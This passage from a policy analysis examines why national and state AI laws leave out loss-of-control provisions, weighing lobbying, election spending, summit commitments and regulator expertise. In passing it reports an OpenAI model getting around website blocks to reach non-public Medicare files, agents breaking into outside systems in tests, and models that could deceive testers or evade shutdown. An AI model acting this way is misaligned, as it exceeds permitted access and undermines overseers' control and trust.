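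Congress was less willing to deregulate. The House of Representatives had put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into that summer's budget bill, and on 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Senators agreed less than the margin suggests. Ted Cruz, who had championed the moratorium, voted to remove it after a compromise with Marsha Blackburn collapsed, and Blackburn was mainly concerned with protecting children and musicians. So hardly any senators voted for removal in order to protect state laws on frontier models, although the vote had that effect.

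Trump then sought a similar result by executive order. On 11 December 2025, he told the White House science office to recommend a federal law that would override conflicting state laws (The Daily Signal, *Administration Mulls AI Regulation Executive Orders, but Substance in Flux*, 2026). The order also set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" ones. An executive order can't repeal a state law, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act later that month. In June 2026, a bipartisan group in the House proposed preempting state AI laws for three years (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026).

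### The reaction to Mythos

In April 2026, Anthropic gave a restricted group of users access to Mythos, a model that could find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. For the first time, the Trump administration considered reviewing the most capable models before release. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said on 6 May that such systems might be released only "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg Government, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026).

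Within two days, Lyons (2026) argued in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* that compulsory vetting would do little for security and would harm innovation and competition in an industry on which US growth relied heavily. The order that Trump signed in June made testing voluntary. Frazier, who had helped propose a scheme of this kind, called the order's vetting section "conspicuously hands-off". The German Marshall Fund's *A Tap on the Brakes?* (2026) described a "small but meaningful shift" in the administration's willingness to give government a role in security.

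This sequence fits the investment explanation well, since officials floated a binding rule, critics warned of the cost, and the final order contained no binding rule. It doesn't prove that the critics changed anyone's mind, because Hassett had only said that the White House was studying the idea. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) relays from Politico that some executives who had backed deregulation came to regard improvised measures, such as that June's export controls on two Anthropic models, as worse than anything Biden had proposed. Their complaint suggests that companies may prefer a predictable law to no law at all.

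However, the reaction to Mythos was about hacking. Hassett spoke of models that create "vulnerabilities", but a model that finds security flaws for its user is still under human control. The episode shows that a vivid enough threat can make a deregulating government consider restraint, but not what that government thought about loss of control.

Better evidence came in September 2026, after companies disclosed that AI agents had broken into outside systems during tests. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes how Trump dismissed warnings about AI safety as a "hoax" and, later that month, signed a safety accord with AI executives. Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. The word "hoax" suggests doubt about the risk more than concern about competition for investment, although a president who wants investment also has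 a reason to express doubt.

Democrats won control of Congress in November (Chow, 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*). A new law would still need the signature of a president who prefers light regulation, or enough votes to override a veto. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) expects the veto to keep any law modest.

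### Australia's two reversals

Australia reversed its policy twice within two years while wanting AI investment throughout, which makes it the most useful case outside the United States.

The guardrails Australia proposed in September 2024 would have applied to high-risk uses of AI and to the most capable general-purpose models. One would have required developers and users to allow for human control or intervention. It resembled Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, but would also have applied directly to general-purpose models. The proposal did not name loss of control as a catastrophic risk, but this requirement was the closest thing to a loss-of-control provision in Australia's plans.

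In August 2025 Australia's Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, recommended against mandatory guardrails for AI. It favoured relying on existing laws to avoid discouraging innovation, according to White & Case's *Australian AI Update* (2026). The government shelved the guardrails in December, when it published its National AI Plan. Johnson (2025), in *Mandatory AI guardrails put 'on hold' with the release of national plan*, wrote that the government had given business what it wanted. Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall (2025), in *Australia's national AI plan has just been released. Who exactly will benefit?*, called the decision a "major reversal".

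The government gave a different reason. *Keep Australians safe*, a chapter of the plan, describes existing laws as strong and largely technology-neutral. The government set up an AI Safety Institute and promised not to hesitate if more regulation proved necessary. The law firm MinterEllison inferred the economic motive. Its *Australia introduces a national AI plan* describes the light touch as "seemingly designed to accelerate investment and innovation". ADM+S, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making, notes that two and a half years of consultation had found existing laws inadequate, and that the government dropped the proposal "with almost no explanation". The official reason therefore contradicted the government's own consultation, which makes the inference about investment more plausible.

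The second reversal began on 15 July 2026, when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised mandatory national AI standards. The details announced that day were mostly about electricity, water and copyright. Clayton Utz's *From Principles to Power Points* (2026) describes a speech that combined the goal of attracting frontier AI investment with conditions on access to the Australian market.

Duties on frontier developers followed on 10 November. Companies would have to:

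- maintain security controls during development and deployment
- manage serious risks from their models
- permit independent evaluations
- report incidents quickly
- publish safety and security frameworks
- keep up with revised standards.

EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) reports that a new regulator could impose significant penalties. The Australian government had not published a bill or given a date for one.

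In June, an OpenAI model researching public spending on medicines got around website blocks and reached non-public files on a Medicare statistics portal. OpenAI told the Australian government in September, through a general inbox that staff checked once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). The government's review of the breach recommended that it consider compulsory reporting of "misaligned behavior" as well as cyber incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* quotes Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke on reporting "when artificial intelligence goes rogue". A law based on the review's recommendation would amount to a naming clause, and it could cover incidents in which nobody was hurt.

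Australia still wanted AI investment when it proposed stricter rules in 2026. OpenAI was helping to build a huge data centre on the edge of Sydney, and ministers argued that the new duties would attract investment by building trust. Australia had also wanted investment when it shelved the guardrails in 2025, so the breach seems to explain the 2026 proposal better than any change in the competition for data centres.

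### Gaps older than the turn

Most of the gaps in these countries' laws predate January 2025. Shortly after California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, Lee-Makiyama and Lozano wrote in *Empires of Exceptionalism* that most governments were waiting to see how AI developed and relying on existing laws and guidance in the meantime. Their examples included an Indian strategy from 2018 and Australia's voluntary ethics principles. Brazil's Senate also approved its AI bill before January 2025. Canada's bill, even as amended, would have left loss of control to later regulations.

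These dates rule out the deregulatory turn as the original cause of most of the gaps. Fear of losing firms could still be a cause, because it is much older than the turn. India's ministry gave in to the country's start-ups in March 2024, and Japanese officials were worrying about slow adoption before Trump's election. The turn may also have kept gaps open that governments would otherwise have filled. Canada is the most likely example, because a new minister inherited a drafted bill and chose not to bring it back.

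### Three laws that passed during it

California, New York and Illinois all enacted their laws between September 2025 and July 2026, while the federal government was trying to stop states from regulating AI, so the turn did not make loss-of-control provisions politically impossible. California had more to lose than anywhere else. Governor Gavin Newsom opened his veto message on SB 1047 by noting that the state was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, but a year later he signed a law that named loss of control.

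Supporters of the explanation could reply that competition weakened these laws even if it didn't stop them. The order of events supports only part of this reply. The shutdown duty was lost when SB 1047 failed, four months before Trump took office. California and New York dropped compulsory outside evaluation during the turn, but Illinois enacted an audit requirement when federal opposition was stronger. If governments were competing for companies, we would expect the opposite, since Illinois could have used a lighter law than California's to attract them.

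### The letters against SB 1047

The debate on SB 1047 left unusually clear evidence of what companies asked for and what they got. In an August 2024 letter to Senator Scott Wiener, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote that the bill would slow innovation and lead engineers and entrepreneurs "to leave the state in search of greater opportunity elsewhere". Wiener replied that the bill would apply to any company doing business in California, so companies that moved would still be covered. He was right about the bill's reach, but a governor might still worry about where companies would hire.

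Anthropic had taken a different approach in July and offered to support the bill if Wiener amended it. It asked him to drop the planned Frontier Model Division and to narrow the state's power to act before any harm occurred. Amendments in August did both. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs". Elon Musk, who owned the developer xAI, also supported the bill.

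The shutdown duty, the provision most relevant to loss of control, survived those amendments and was lost only when the whole bill was vetoed. Until then, pressure from firms had visibly affected enforcement and the planned regulator, but not this duty.

Several Democrats in Congress also wrote to Newsom opposing the bill. Lee-Makiyama and Lozano recount that Representatives Anna Eshoo and Ro Khanna said it would "stifle technical innovation in Silicon Valley", while the Democrats complained in their joint letter that methods for assessing AI risk were immature. Newsom could have found either the competition or the expertise objection persuasive, but his formal reasons were closer to the one about expertise.

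### How industry helped to weaken RAISE

The governor and the legislature negotiated most of the cuts to New York's RAISE Act in private, but the timing suggests that pressure from firms played a part. In August 2025, two months after the legislature approved RAISE, investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which are campaign groups that can spend unlimited sums on US elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. In November, the network named Assemblymember Alex Bores, a co-author of RAISE, as its first target. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December, on the understanding that legislators would weaken it.

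Yet the negotiations that removed the ban on deploying unreasonably risky models also added loss of control to the listed risks. If industry lawyers helped write the final text, they evidently objected more to bans, audits and fines than to listing another risk.

One developer, Anthropic, had asked for a very similar rule. In July 2025 it published a proposed transparency law that would have required large developers to address harms from "misaligned model autonomy" along with weapons risks. CSIS says Anthropic explicitly intended the proposal to inform legislators while they were debating the state bills. SB 53 took its final form two months later, and Anthropic endorsed it. The proposal can't be the only source of the SB 53 clause, since California's expert report had already discussed the risk. But the proposal makes it hard to blame industry opposition alone for the absence of clauses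 naming the risk elsewhere.

### Election money on both sides

AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 congressional seats in the 2026 elections (Sataua, 2026, *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*). One network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a national standard. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million. A rival network, Public First, supports stronger safeguards and has substantial backing from Anthropic. Election filings show that Amodei personally gave Public First $1 million (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*).

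The two networks fought hardest over Bores, who ran in a June Democratic primary for Congress in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result is weak evidence of what Democratic voters thought of RAISE.

After that, the networks shifted away from close races. Sledge calculated that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most Republicans whom either network backed in the closest races lost. Two pro-industry groups had spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham's Senate campaign in South Carolina, where her opponent nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". On election night, voters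 also rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Politicians who fear losing a data centre to another state may have misjudged what local voters want.

These large sums are weak evidence about why laws omit loss of control, because SB 53 and RAISE were already law when most of the money was spent. The spending could still affect future laws by frightening other legislators, which was part of the plan. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes the industry-backed groups as trying to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who push for them. Election filings would not show whether a legislator decided against sponsoring a bill out of fear of this spending. The spending evidently didn't deter everyone, since the governor of Illinois signed SB 315 within weeks of Bores's defeat.

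### Why lobbying did not stop Europe's rules

Companies lobbied the EU intensively in 2023, when it was deciding whether to regulate general-purpose models. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence, calculated that 86 percent of senior Commission officials' meetings on AI that year were with industry. In May, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might stop operating in the EU if it couldn't comply with the planned law, but withdrew the remark within days. In June, more than 150 executives from companies such as Siemens and Renault warned in an open letter that the draft law would damage Europe's competitiveness.

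Fear for domestic firms was strong too. In November, France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing binding rules for these models with codes of conduct that would initially carry no sanctions. France had Mistral AI to protect, and Germany had Aleph Alpha. Negotiators still agreed on binding duties the next month, even though both forms of the explanation applied in Europe, probably more visibly than in most countries without such rules.

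One reason may be the size of the market. Altman's quick retreat suggests that leaving the EU was never an attractive option for OpenAI, whereas a company could more easily do without Chile or Kenya. Lee-Makiyama and Lozano offer another reason. If the EU had delayed, member states might have passed conflicting laws and split the single market, a risk California did not face. They also claim that EU industrial planners wanted to slow American and Chinese rivals while Europe caught up. They give little evidence for this, but it points to a weakness in the competition explanation, since competition can also be a reason to regulate.

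The European Union passed the AI Act before governments turned their attention to competing for AI investment. It might not have passed the same duties on loss of control in 2025, although it did not change them when it revised the Act in 2026.

### Inferring motives from dates and spending

A 2024 interview study helps to explain why lobbying records miss much of what companies do to influence policy. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve an industry at the public's expense. Fifteen described agenda-setting, where companies influence which problems and solutions policymakers consider. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy, and ten mentioned influence over academic research. The study records what these experts believed and doesn't measure how often capture occurs.

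If the experts are right, pressure is most effective before anyone drafts a bill, so it leaves no deleted clause as evidence. Anthropic's 2025 proposal was public agenda-setting, and it favoured naming the risk. Private pressure at that stage could have kept a shutdown duty out of SB 53's first draft, but the 2024 veto explains its absence just as well.

Dates are more useful for ruling causes out than for confirming them. The deregulatory turn can't have caused South Korea's omission in 2024, and election spending in 2026 can't have weakened a law signed in 2025. A change that follows an objection is weaker evidence that the objection caused it, because legislators may have had their own doubts about the provision. The August amendments to SB 1047 are among the few cases where a company asked for specific changes and got them within weeks. Spending totals are even less informative, because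 both sides spent heavily and the larger sum in the Bores race went to the candidate who lost.

Most countries without a loss-of-control provision have no lobbying letters or spending records to examine. Their ministers often talk about investment, but they rarely say they considered a duty on frontier developers and dropped it to attract a data centre. Australia came closest, but its official reason was that existing laws were good enough.

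## Voluntary commitments and summits: substitute for law or step towards it?

In May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks. A journalist asked Britain's technology department whether such promises were enough and when it would push for mandatory commitments. The department replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves", according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. Britain still had no law on frontier models in December 2026. California, by contrast, legally requires the publication of safety frameworks.

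One view is that voluntary commitments replace law, because ministers can point to a promise whenever somebody asks for a bill, which reduces the pressure to legislate. A rival view is that they lead to law, because companies work out in practice what a safety framework should contain and legislators then copy it. Companies also have less reason to fight a duty they already perform. Only the first view supports the explanation that countries lack loss-of-control provisions because their governments prefer voluntary commitments.

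### Four summits

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, November 2023) attributes the main dangers of frontier AI to deliberate misuse or "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The twenty-eight countries and the EU that agreed to it resolved to study these risks together and to build "risk-based policies" at home. They also agreed that countries should consider a "pro-innovation" approach to regulation. A government could pass a strict AI law, or none, and still comply with the declaration.

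Ministers from 27 countries and the EU were much more specific in Seoul six months later. Their *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) lists loss of control, along with help with chemical and biological weapons, as a possible source of severe risk. It describes models that are able or inclined to evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission. The ministers hoped to have proposals before the next summit, in Paris, on where such risks become severe. China and Brazil had signed at Bletchley but did not join this statement.

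The companies made their promises in a separate document, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces. Each company would set thresholds at which a severe risk became intolerable and publish a framework for staying below them. If it could not stay below them, it promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The document refers only to "severe risks", never to loss of control, and each company decides which risks to include. When the UK government announced the commitments, it gave misuse by "bad actors" as its example.

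Governments had therefore named loss of control and promised little about it, while companies had made firmer promises without naming it.

In February 2025, about sixty countries at the Paris summit signed a statement that didn't mention loss of control and contained none of the thresholds that ministers had hoped to propose. It praised the earlier summits and noted the companies' promises, but its own undertakings on risk concerned information integrity and transparency. The United States and Britain declined to sign. Britain complained, among other things, that the statement did too little on national security.

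A year later, both countries endorsed the declaration from the New Delhi summit, as did China and 87 others. The text, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), contains the word "voluntary" ten times and does not mention loss of control. Its passage on security recognises the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures". Companies also made new commitments in New Delhi, but these were about sharing data on how people use AI and improving it in under-represented languages (Perrigo, 2026). Michael Kratsios, a White House official, told the summit that the United States "totally" rejected global governance of AI. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes the summit series as having moved from existential risk to AI's practical impact.

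This history fits poorly with the first claim. If governments had chosen to handle loss of control through promises, they would probably have kept renewing them. Instead, they dropped the risk from their joint texts nine months after describing it most precisely. The 2024 commitments still stood and the AI safety institutes kept testing models, so governments hadn't abandoned the voluntary approach, but they had stopped using summits to apply it to loss of control.

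Signing at Bletchley also made little visible difference to later laws. Twelve jurisdictions have no apparent loss-of-control provision in binding law. Nine of them signed (Brazil, Canada, Chile, Israel, Japan, Kenya, Nigeria, Singapore and Switzerland) and three did not (Peru, South Africa and Taiwan). The companies' promises gave most of these governments little to rely on either. Under the Seoul text, companies are to consult their "home governments" about thresholds where appropriate, and of the nine, only Canada was home to one of the first sixteen signatories.

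### Why Britain has waited

Britain, which hosted the first summit at Bletchley, is the best place to look for promises that replaced a law. Just before the summit, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said that Britain would not rush to regulate, and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they didn't yet fully understand. His reason was more about expertise than about trust in companies. In the meantime, the government relied on voluntary testing. Four developers had agreed at Bletchley to open their models to testing before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not done so, according to a Politico report cited by Computer Weekly. A month later, the government announced more voluntary promises.

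Labour won the July 2024 election with a manifesto that promised binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. The King's Speech that month, which sets out a government's plans for legislation, repeated the aim in vaguer terms. No such bill had followed by December 2026. In October 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described a government still struggling to agree how far the rules should go and which risks they should cover.

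By October 2026 ministers no longer argued that promises were enough. The AI minister, Narayan, wrote in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), a statement to Parliament on 12 October, that the government "cannot rely solely on the companies" to assess and manage the risks. A Cabinet Office press release from the same day, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), lists "AI loss of control risk" among the dangers the government might address through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is meant to protect essential services such as hospitals and utilities. The government also said it would look at how to identify and report near misses, which most reporting duties elsewhere leave out.

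A week later the government tabled an amendment. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says it is meant to help understand AI security incidents and prevent repeats, with secondary legislation and consultation to follow. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), a critical opinion piece, reads the clause far more broadly, as letting ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their products, require them to run their own tests, and impose sanctions on any that refuse. On this reading, a developer could be covered by the law if, for example, an energy company used its model.

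If Smith is right, the clause would turn part of the Bletchley testing arrangement into law, and Britain would be evidence that voluntary commitments are a step towards law as well as a substitute for it. But the clause's trigger is a poor fit for loss of control, because a model that escaped its developer's control before any hospital or power company used it might not be covered.

On 6 December, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a law on frontier AI and said that independent testing before release should not become a legal duty. Constantin (2026) reports in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* that his main worry was that Britain would lose access to the newest models. Reynolds also said that no single country could pass such a law, and that having rules but nobody to regulate was as bad as having all the players and no rules.

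None of this is an argument that voluntary commitments work. Reynolds's first reason is related to competition for AI investment, although he feared losing the product rather than the data centre. His last reason is the plainest statement so far by a minister that countries without a frontier developer have nobody to regulate.

The best British evidence that voluntary commitments substitute for law comes from The Guardian, as relayed by Constantin. Officials feared that the country's AI Security Institute could lose its early access to American models if the government created a new regulator. Companies gave that access voluntarily and could withdraw it, so the arrangement had itself become a reason not to legislate. These officials were worried about losing cooperation, whereas in the usual account companies' promises reassure ministers.

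Smith cites a finding by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, that companies had delayed or withheld 7 percent of model releases in Britain and 11 percent in the EU, compared with the United States. The difference is modest, given that the EU imposes binding duties on frontier developers and Britain has no frontier law. Avoiding legislation does not secure access either, since the US export order of June 2026 cut non-US citizens off from two Anthropic models although Britain had passed no AI law that could have provoked it. Still, companies might treat a British law more harshly than the EU's, because they can more easily do without the smaller market.

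Pressure for a law also continued. In September, Kelly reported in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (2026) that members of the House of Lords wanted emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems. In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in British safeguards, including no mandatory incident reporting, no enforceable containment for models in training, and no power to halt deployment. The committee, which has members from three parties, objected that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to a model before release, or any action when the company and the government disagree about its safety. Its chair, Liam Byrne, said after Reynolds's interview that Parliament could still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

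### Washington's voluntary tests

In the United States, a voluntary scheme replaced a compulsory one that officials had only begun to discuss. President Trump's order of June 2026 set up a framework under which companies can choose whether to give the government access to models before release. CSIS reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (formerly the US AI Safety Institute) separately agreed to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.

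Such tests could reveal a model that evades its controls, if the testers look for that. But they come late for this risk, because a developer may have been using the model internally for months before anyone outside sees it.

This episode looks more like substitution than the British one does, because the voluntary scheme came within weeks of talk of a compulsory one. The scheme may have relieved the White House of the need to act, but it didn't end the demand for law in Congress. On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, whose section on frontier models follows the state laws. By September, leading senators were negotiating a power to block unsafe releases.

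### Did the companies keep their word?

The Seoul commitments have no inspector and no penalties, so outside groups have done the checking. CSIS collects results from three of them:

- The Midas Project's Seoul Commitment Tracker grades companies on how well they have honoured the Seoul text. Anthropic received a B–, and the other leading developers a C or worse.
- SaferAI rates the risk management described in companies' published frameworks. The best company scored 34 percent, and SaferAI called every company's practices "weak to very weak".
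- The Future of Life Institute's 2025 AI Safety Index grades large developers on their safety and security measures. It found that three of seven reported substantive tests for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as bioterrorism or cyberterrorism.

Only the Midas Project's grades directly measure whether companies kept their promises. A company could comply fully with the Seoul text and still score badly with SaferAI, because the text lets each company choose its own thresholds. The Future of Life Institute's count depends on what companies report, so a developer that tests thoroughly but publishes little would look worse than it is. All three groups advocate for AI safety, and none of their figures covers loss of control separately. The figures are still fairly good evidence that the promises were too loosely written or kept to substitute for a law.

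The number of published frameworks is harder to interpret. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies for 2025, and the list of signatories grew to twenty, but the compliance rate may not be 60 percent, because the count could miss a signatory that published its framework earlier and left it unchanged.

The promise to withhold a dangerous model has had one prominent test, Anthropic's restricted release of its Mythos model. CSIS considers the restriction consistent with the Seoul pledge, but points out that "no authority could have compelled that decision" and that another company might have decided differently. The danger in that case was misuse, so it is weak evidence of what a company would do if its own model resisted control. The developer might not recognise that such a model had crossed its threshold, since a model that deceives its developer could also deceive the people testing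 it.

CSIS sees the poor marks as a reason to move from promises to law. Britain's experience in 2024 shows that governments need not draw that conclusion.

### From promise to statute in California

SB 53 is the best evidence that voluntary commitments are a step towards law. It requires large developers to do much of what the Seoul signatories promised, and lets the state fine them for breaking their own frameworks.

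| | Seoul commitments, 2024 | SB 53, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Promised | Required |
| Who sets the risk thresholds | The company | The company |
| Withholding a model that is too dangerous | Promised | Not required, but enforceable if the company's framework promises it |
| Changing the approach later | Allowed, with public reasons | Allowed, with public reasons |
| Loss of control | Not mentioned | Named |
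| Penalty for a breach | None | Up to $1 million |

California did not make the strongest promise a general duty, and New York dropped a similar ban before its law was final. The parts of the commitments that became law were mostly about documents.

The companies' voluntary commitments can explain why American states regulate through safety frameworks, but not why those frameworks must cover loss of control, which the commitments don't mention. That risk had, however, already appeared in President Biden's 2023 order, the Seoul ministers' statement and Anthropic's proposed transparency law.

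CSIS compared nine texts: six state bills, the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, the Seoul commitments and Anthropic's proposal. All nine have developers write and publish a safety framework, assess risks and reduce them. To explain the similarities, CSIS points to the people involved in both the American and European debates and to Biden's order, which it considers the first internationally influential document on frontier AI. The order's computing threshold became a reference point for most of the state bills and a benchmark for the EU's negotiators. CSIS also cites a 2025 comparison by Oxford researchers, which found that the companies' own frameworks had a great deal in common with the EU Code.

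On this account, the promises and the laws shaped each other, and companies influenced both. CSIS suggests that SB 53 then had a "lock-in effect": once a mild version existed, the New York and Massachusetts bills quickly moved towards it. The measures with the widest support were a "minimum common denominator" that did not include the shutdown duty.

A law that copies voluntary commitments is a step towards regulation, but it can also take the place of a stronger law. SB 53 passed after a bill with a shutdown duty had failed. It mainly requires companies to write down, publish and follow what many of them had already promised.

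### What the order of events can prove

The companies' Seoul promises were sixteen months old when Governor Newsom signed SB 53, so such promises don't always prevent legislation. It is less clear that they led to it, because an earlier California bill, SB 1047, already required a written safety protocol when Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024, three months before the Seoul summit. California's Senate passed that bill on 21 May, the same day that the companies made their promises. Anthropic and OpenAI had both published frameworks in 2023, and these could have inspired the bill and the summit text separately.

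It is even harder to infer cause from the order of events where no law followed. To show that promises replaced a British law, we would need to know that ministers would otherwise have passed one. The department's reply about Seoul is some evidence of this, but the government had several other reasons to delay: the party in power changed, ministers failed to agree on the scope of a bill, and they feared losing access to American models.

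In South Korea, the timing of the Seoul summit and the country's AI act is weak evidence of whether voluntary commitments substituted for law. South Korea co-hosted the summit, and its ministers joined the statement about models that evade human oversight. Two Korean companies, Naver and Samsung Electronics, signed the commitments. Seven months later the National Assembly passed an AI act that has binding duties but doesn't mention loss of control. Legislators may have thought the summit had dealt with that risk, or the people who drafted the act may never have read the summit statement.

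## Do regulators lack the expertise?

Britain employs more than a hundred technical staff to test frontier models, but no British law requires developers to submit to the tests. California has a law on frontier models, but developers report incidents under it to an agency that mostly handles disasters, grants and the 911 telephone system. If governments left loss of control out of their laws because they lacked expertise, one would expect Britain to be more likely than California to have a law on frontier models.

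"Lack of expertise" can mean that legislators don't know how to draft a workable clause, or that regulators couldn't tell whether a developer was obeying it. Either shortage could be worse in some countries than in others, whereas all countries face the same immature science.

### Can legislators write the clause?

Naming loss of control in a law takes little expertise, because a legislature can copy the words from California, as New York and Illinois did. Bans and technical duties are harder to write. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version of New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, she objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments that followed borrowed from California's text, which seems to have fixed the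 drafting problem. They also cut the maximum fines, which were already specific dollar amounts, so vagueness can't have been the only objection.

To write a shutdown duty, drafters have to decide what counts as shutting a model down and which copies the duty covers. California's legislature settled on a definition in 2024. Two years later, Governor Gavin Newsom asked for technical advice before anyone drafted a bill. His *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), signed on 18 September, gave the state's Government Operations Agency until 16 November to assess the "technical feasibility and potential efficacy" of several changes to the law. These included a "kill switch" for frontier models, which an independent organisation would continually check, and a wider duty to report loss-of-control incidents.

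The agency consulted the Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts, including Rob Reich, a former senior adviser to the US AI Safety Institute. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), which announced the results, recommends that developers prepare verified shutdown protocols to go with the state's proposed emergency power. With their help, the agency produced the recommendation in two months, but this does not prove that a shutdown would work on a model that resists it.

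There is some evidence of weak drafting elsewhere. Schwab and colleagues found that 58 percent of the instruments in their twenty jurisdictions impose provisions on general-purpose AI without defining it. Only five of the twenty binding instruments contain a definition. A missing definition isn't always a flaw, since a criminal statute on faked sexual images can work without one. The provisions on testing are stronger evidence. They mention sixteen methods, such as red-teaming and audits, but most don't specify which benchmark to use or what would count as failing.

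Drafters in many countries know what the tests are called but have not said what passing one would mean. This could explain why a law is vague about loss of control, but it doesn't explain well why a law doesn't mention the risk at all, since even a vague law can name it. The explanation is especially weak for South Korea, where officials wrote a three-part test for deciding which models their rules cover.

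### Eleven places that test, one that can act

Eleven of the twenty jurisdictions have a body for evaluating advanced AI: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the EU. Schwab and colleagues found that only the EU's AI Office can act on its findings, through the Commission's powers. The other ten bodies can test and advise but cannot make a developer change a model. The researchers conclude that the gap outside the EU is "in authority rather than in capability".

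The first half of that conclusion is well supported, because the team checked each body's legal powers. The second half is weaker, because the study records which institutes exist and what they are supposed to do, which is little evidence of whether a particular institute could detect a model that was hiding its abilities.

The people who understand AI models mostly work in different organisations from the people who can issue orders. Of 31 bodies that governments have created or proposed specifically for AI, only four have enforcement powers: the EU AI Office, two bodies in the United Arab Emirates, and a Kenyan office that so far has only been proposed in a bill. Older regulators have such powers much more often, but over banks, broadcasters and telecoms companies.

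Canada's government promised in 2026 to expand its safety institute, now called the Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science institute, and its national research council has advertised for someone to evaluate frontier models. But a Canadian expert whom Schwab and colleagues interviewed expected no general AI law, because the expert saw commercialising AI as the government's priority. This supports competition for investment as the explanation, rather than a lack of expertise.

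South Korea's institute has no enforcement powers, although the country's AI act binds developers. Japan's institute has none either, but the Japanese government can exert pressure as a customer. Its 2026 procurement guideline requires AI systems to be tested before use and after major updates. One Japanese interviewee said companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". A lack of formal power may therefore matter less in Japan than in Canada, at least for companies that want government contracts.

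Governments may be building up expertise so that they can legislate later. Schwab and colleagues say that governments usually build capacity before they impose obligations, and they count 23 provisions that set up institutes, testing programmes and the like without requiring anyone to undergo a test. If so, a lack of expertise would explain why these countries are legislating late. But a government can evidently legislate before it hires testers, as the EU did. The EU's duties on frontier developers have applied since August 2025, while the Commission has only promised to fund an EU testing capacity by 2027.

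### America's underfunded testers

The study excludes the United States, where capability does seem to be lacking. Gates and Szakal (2026) report in *NIST Budget Update* that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is part of the federal standards agency NIST, has a budget of $11 million, and that the administration has requested $28 million for 2027. Representative Jay Obernolte, who is sponsoring legislation to give the Center a statutory basis, thinks it probably needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. The White House science director, Michael Kratsios, agreed at a House hearing in January that it could "certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026). The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a draft federal bill by Obernolte and Trahan (2026), also includes a section on the Center.

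The administration asked for the increase while proposing to cut NIST's laboratory budget by about 14 percent, so it evidently regards AI testing as a priority. Its stated purposes for the money include spreading American AI abroad, studying Chinese models, and testing for cyber, chemical and biological threats, but not loss of control. The increase could therefore leave the government well equipped to identify models that help terrorists without improving its ability to identify models that evade their developers.

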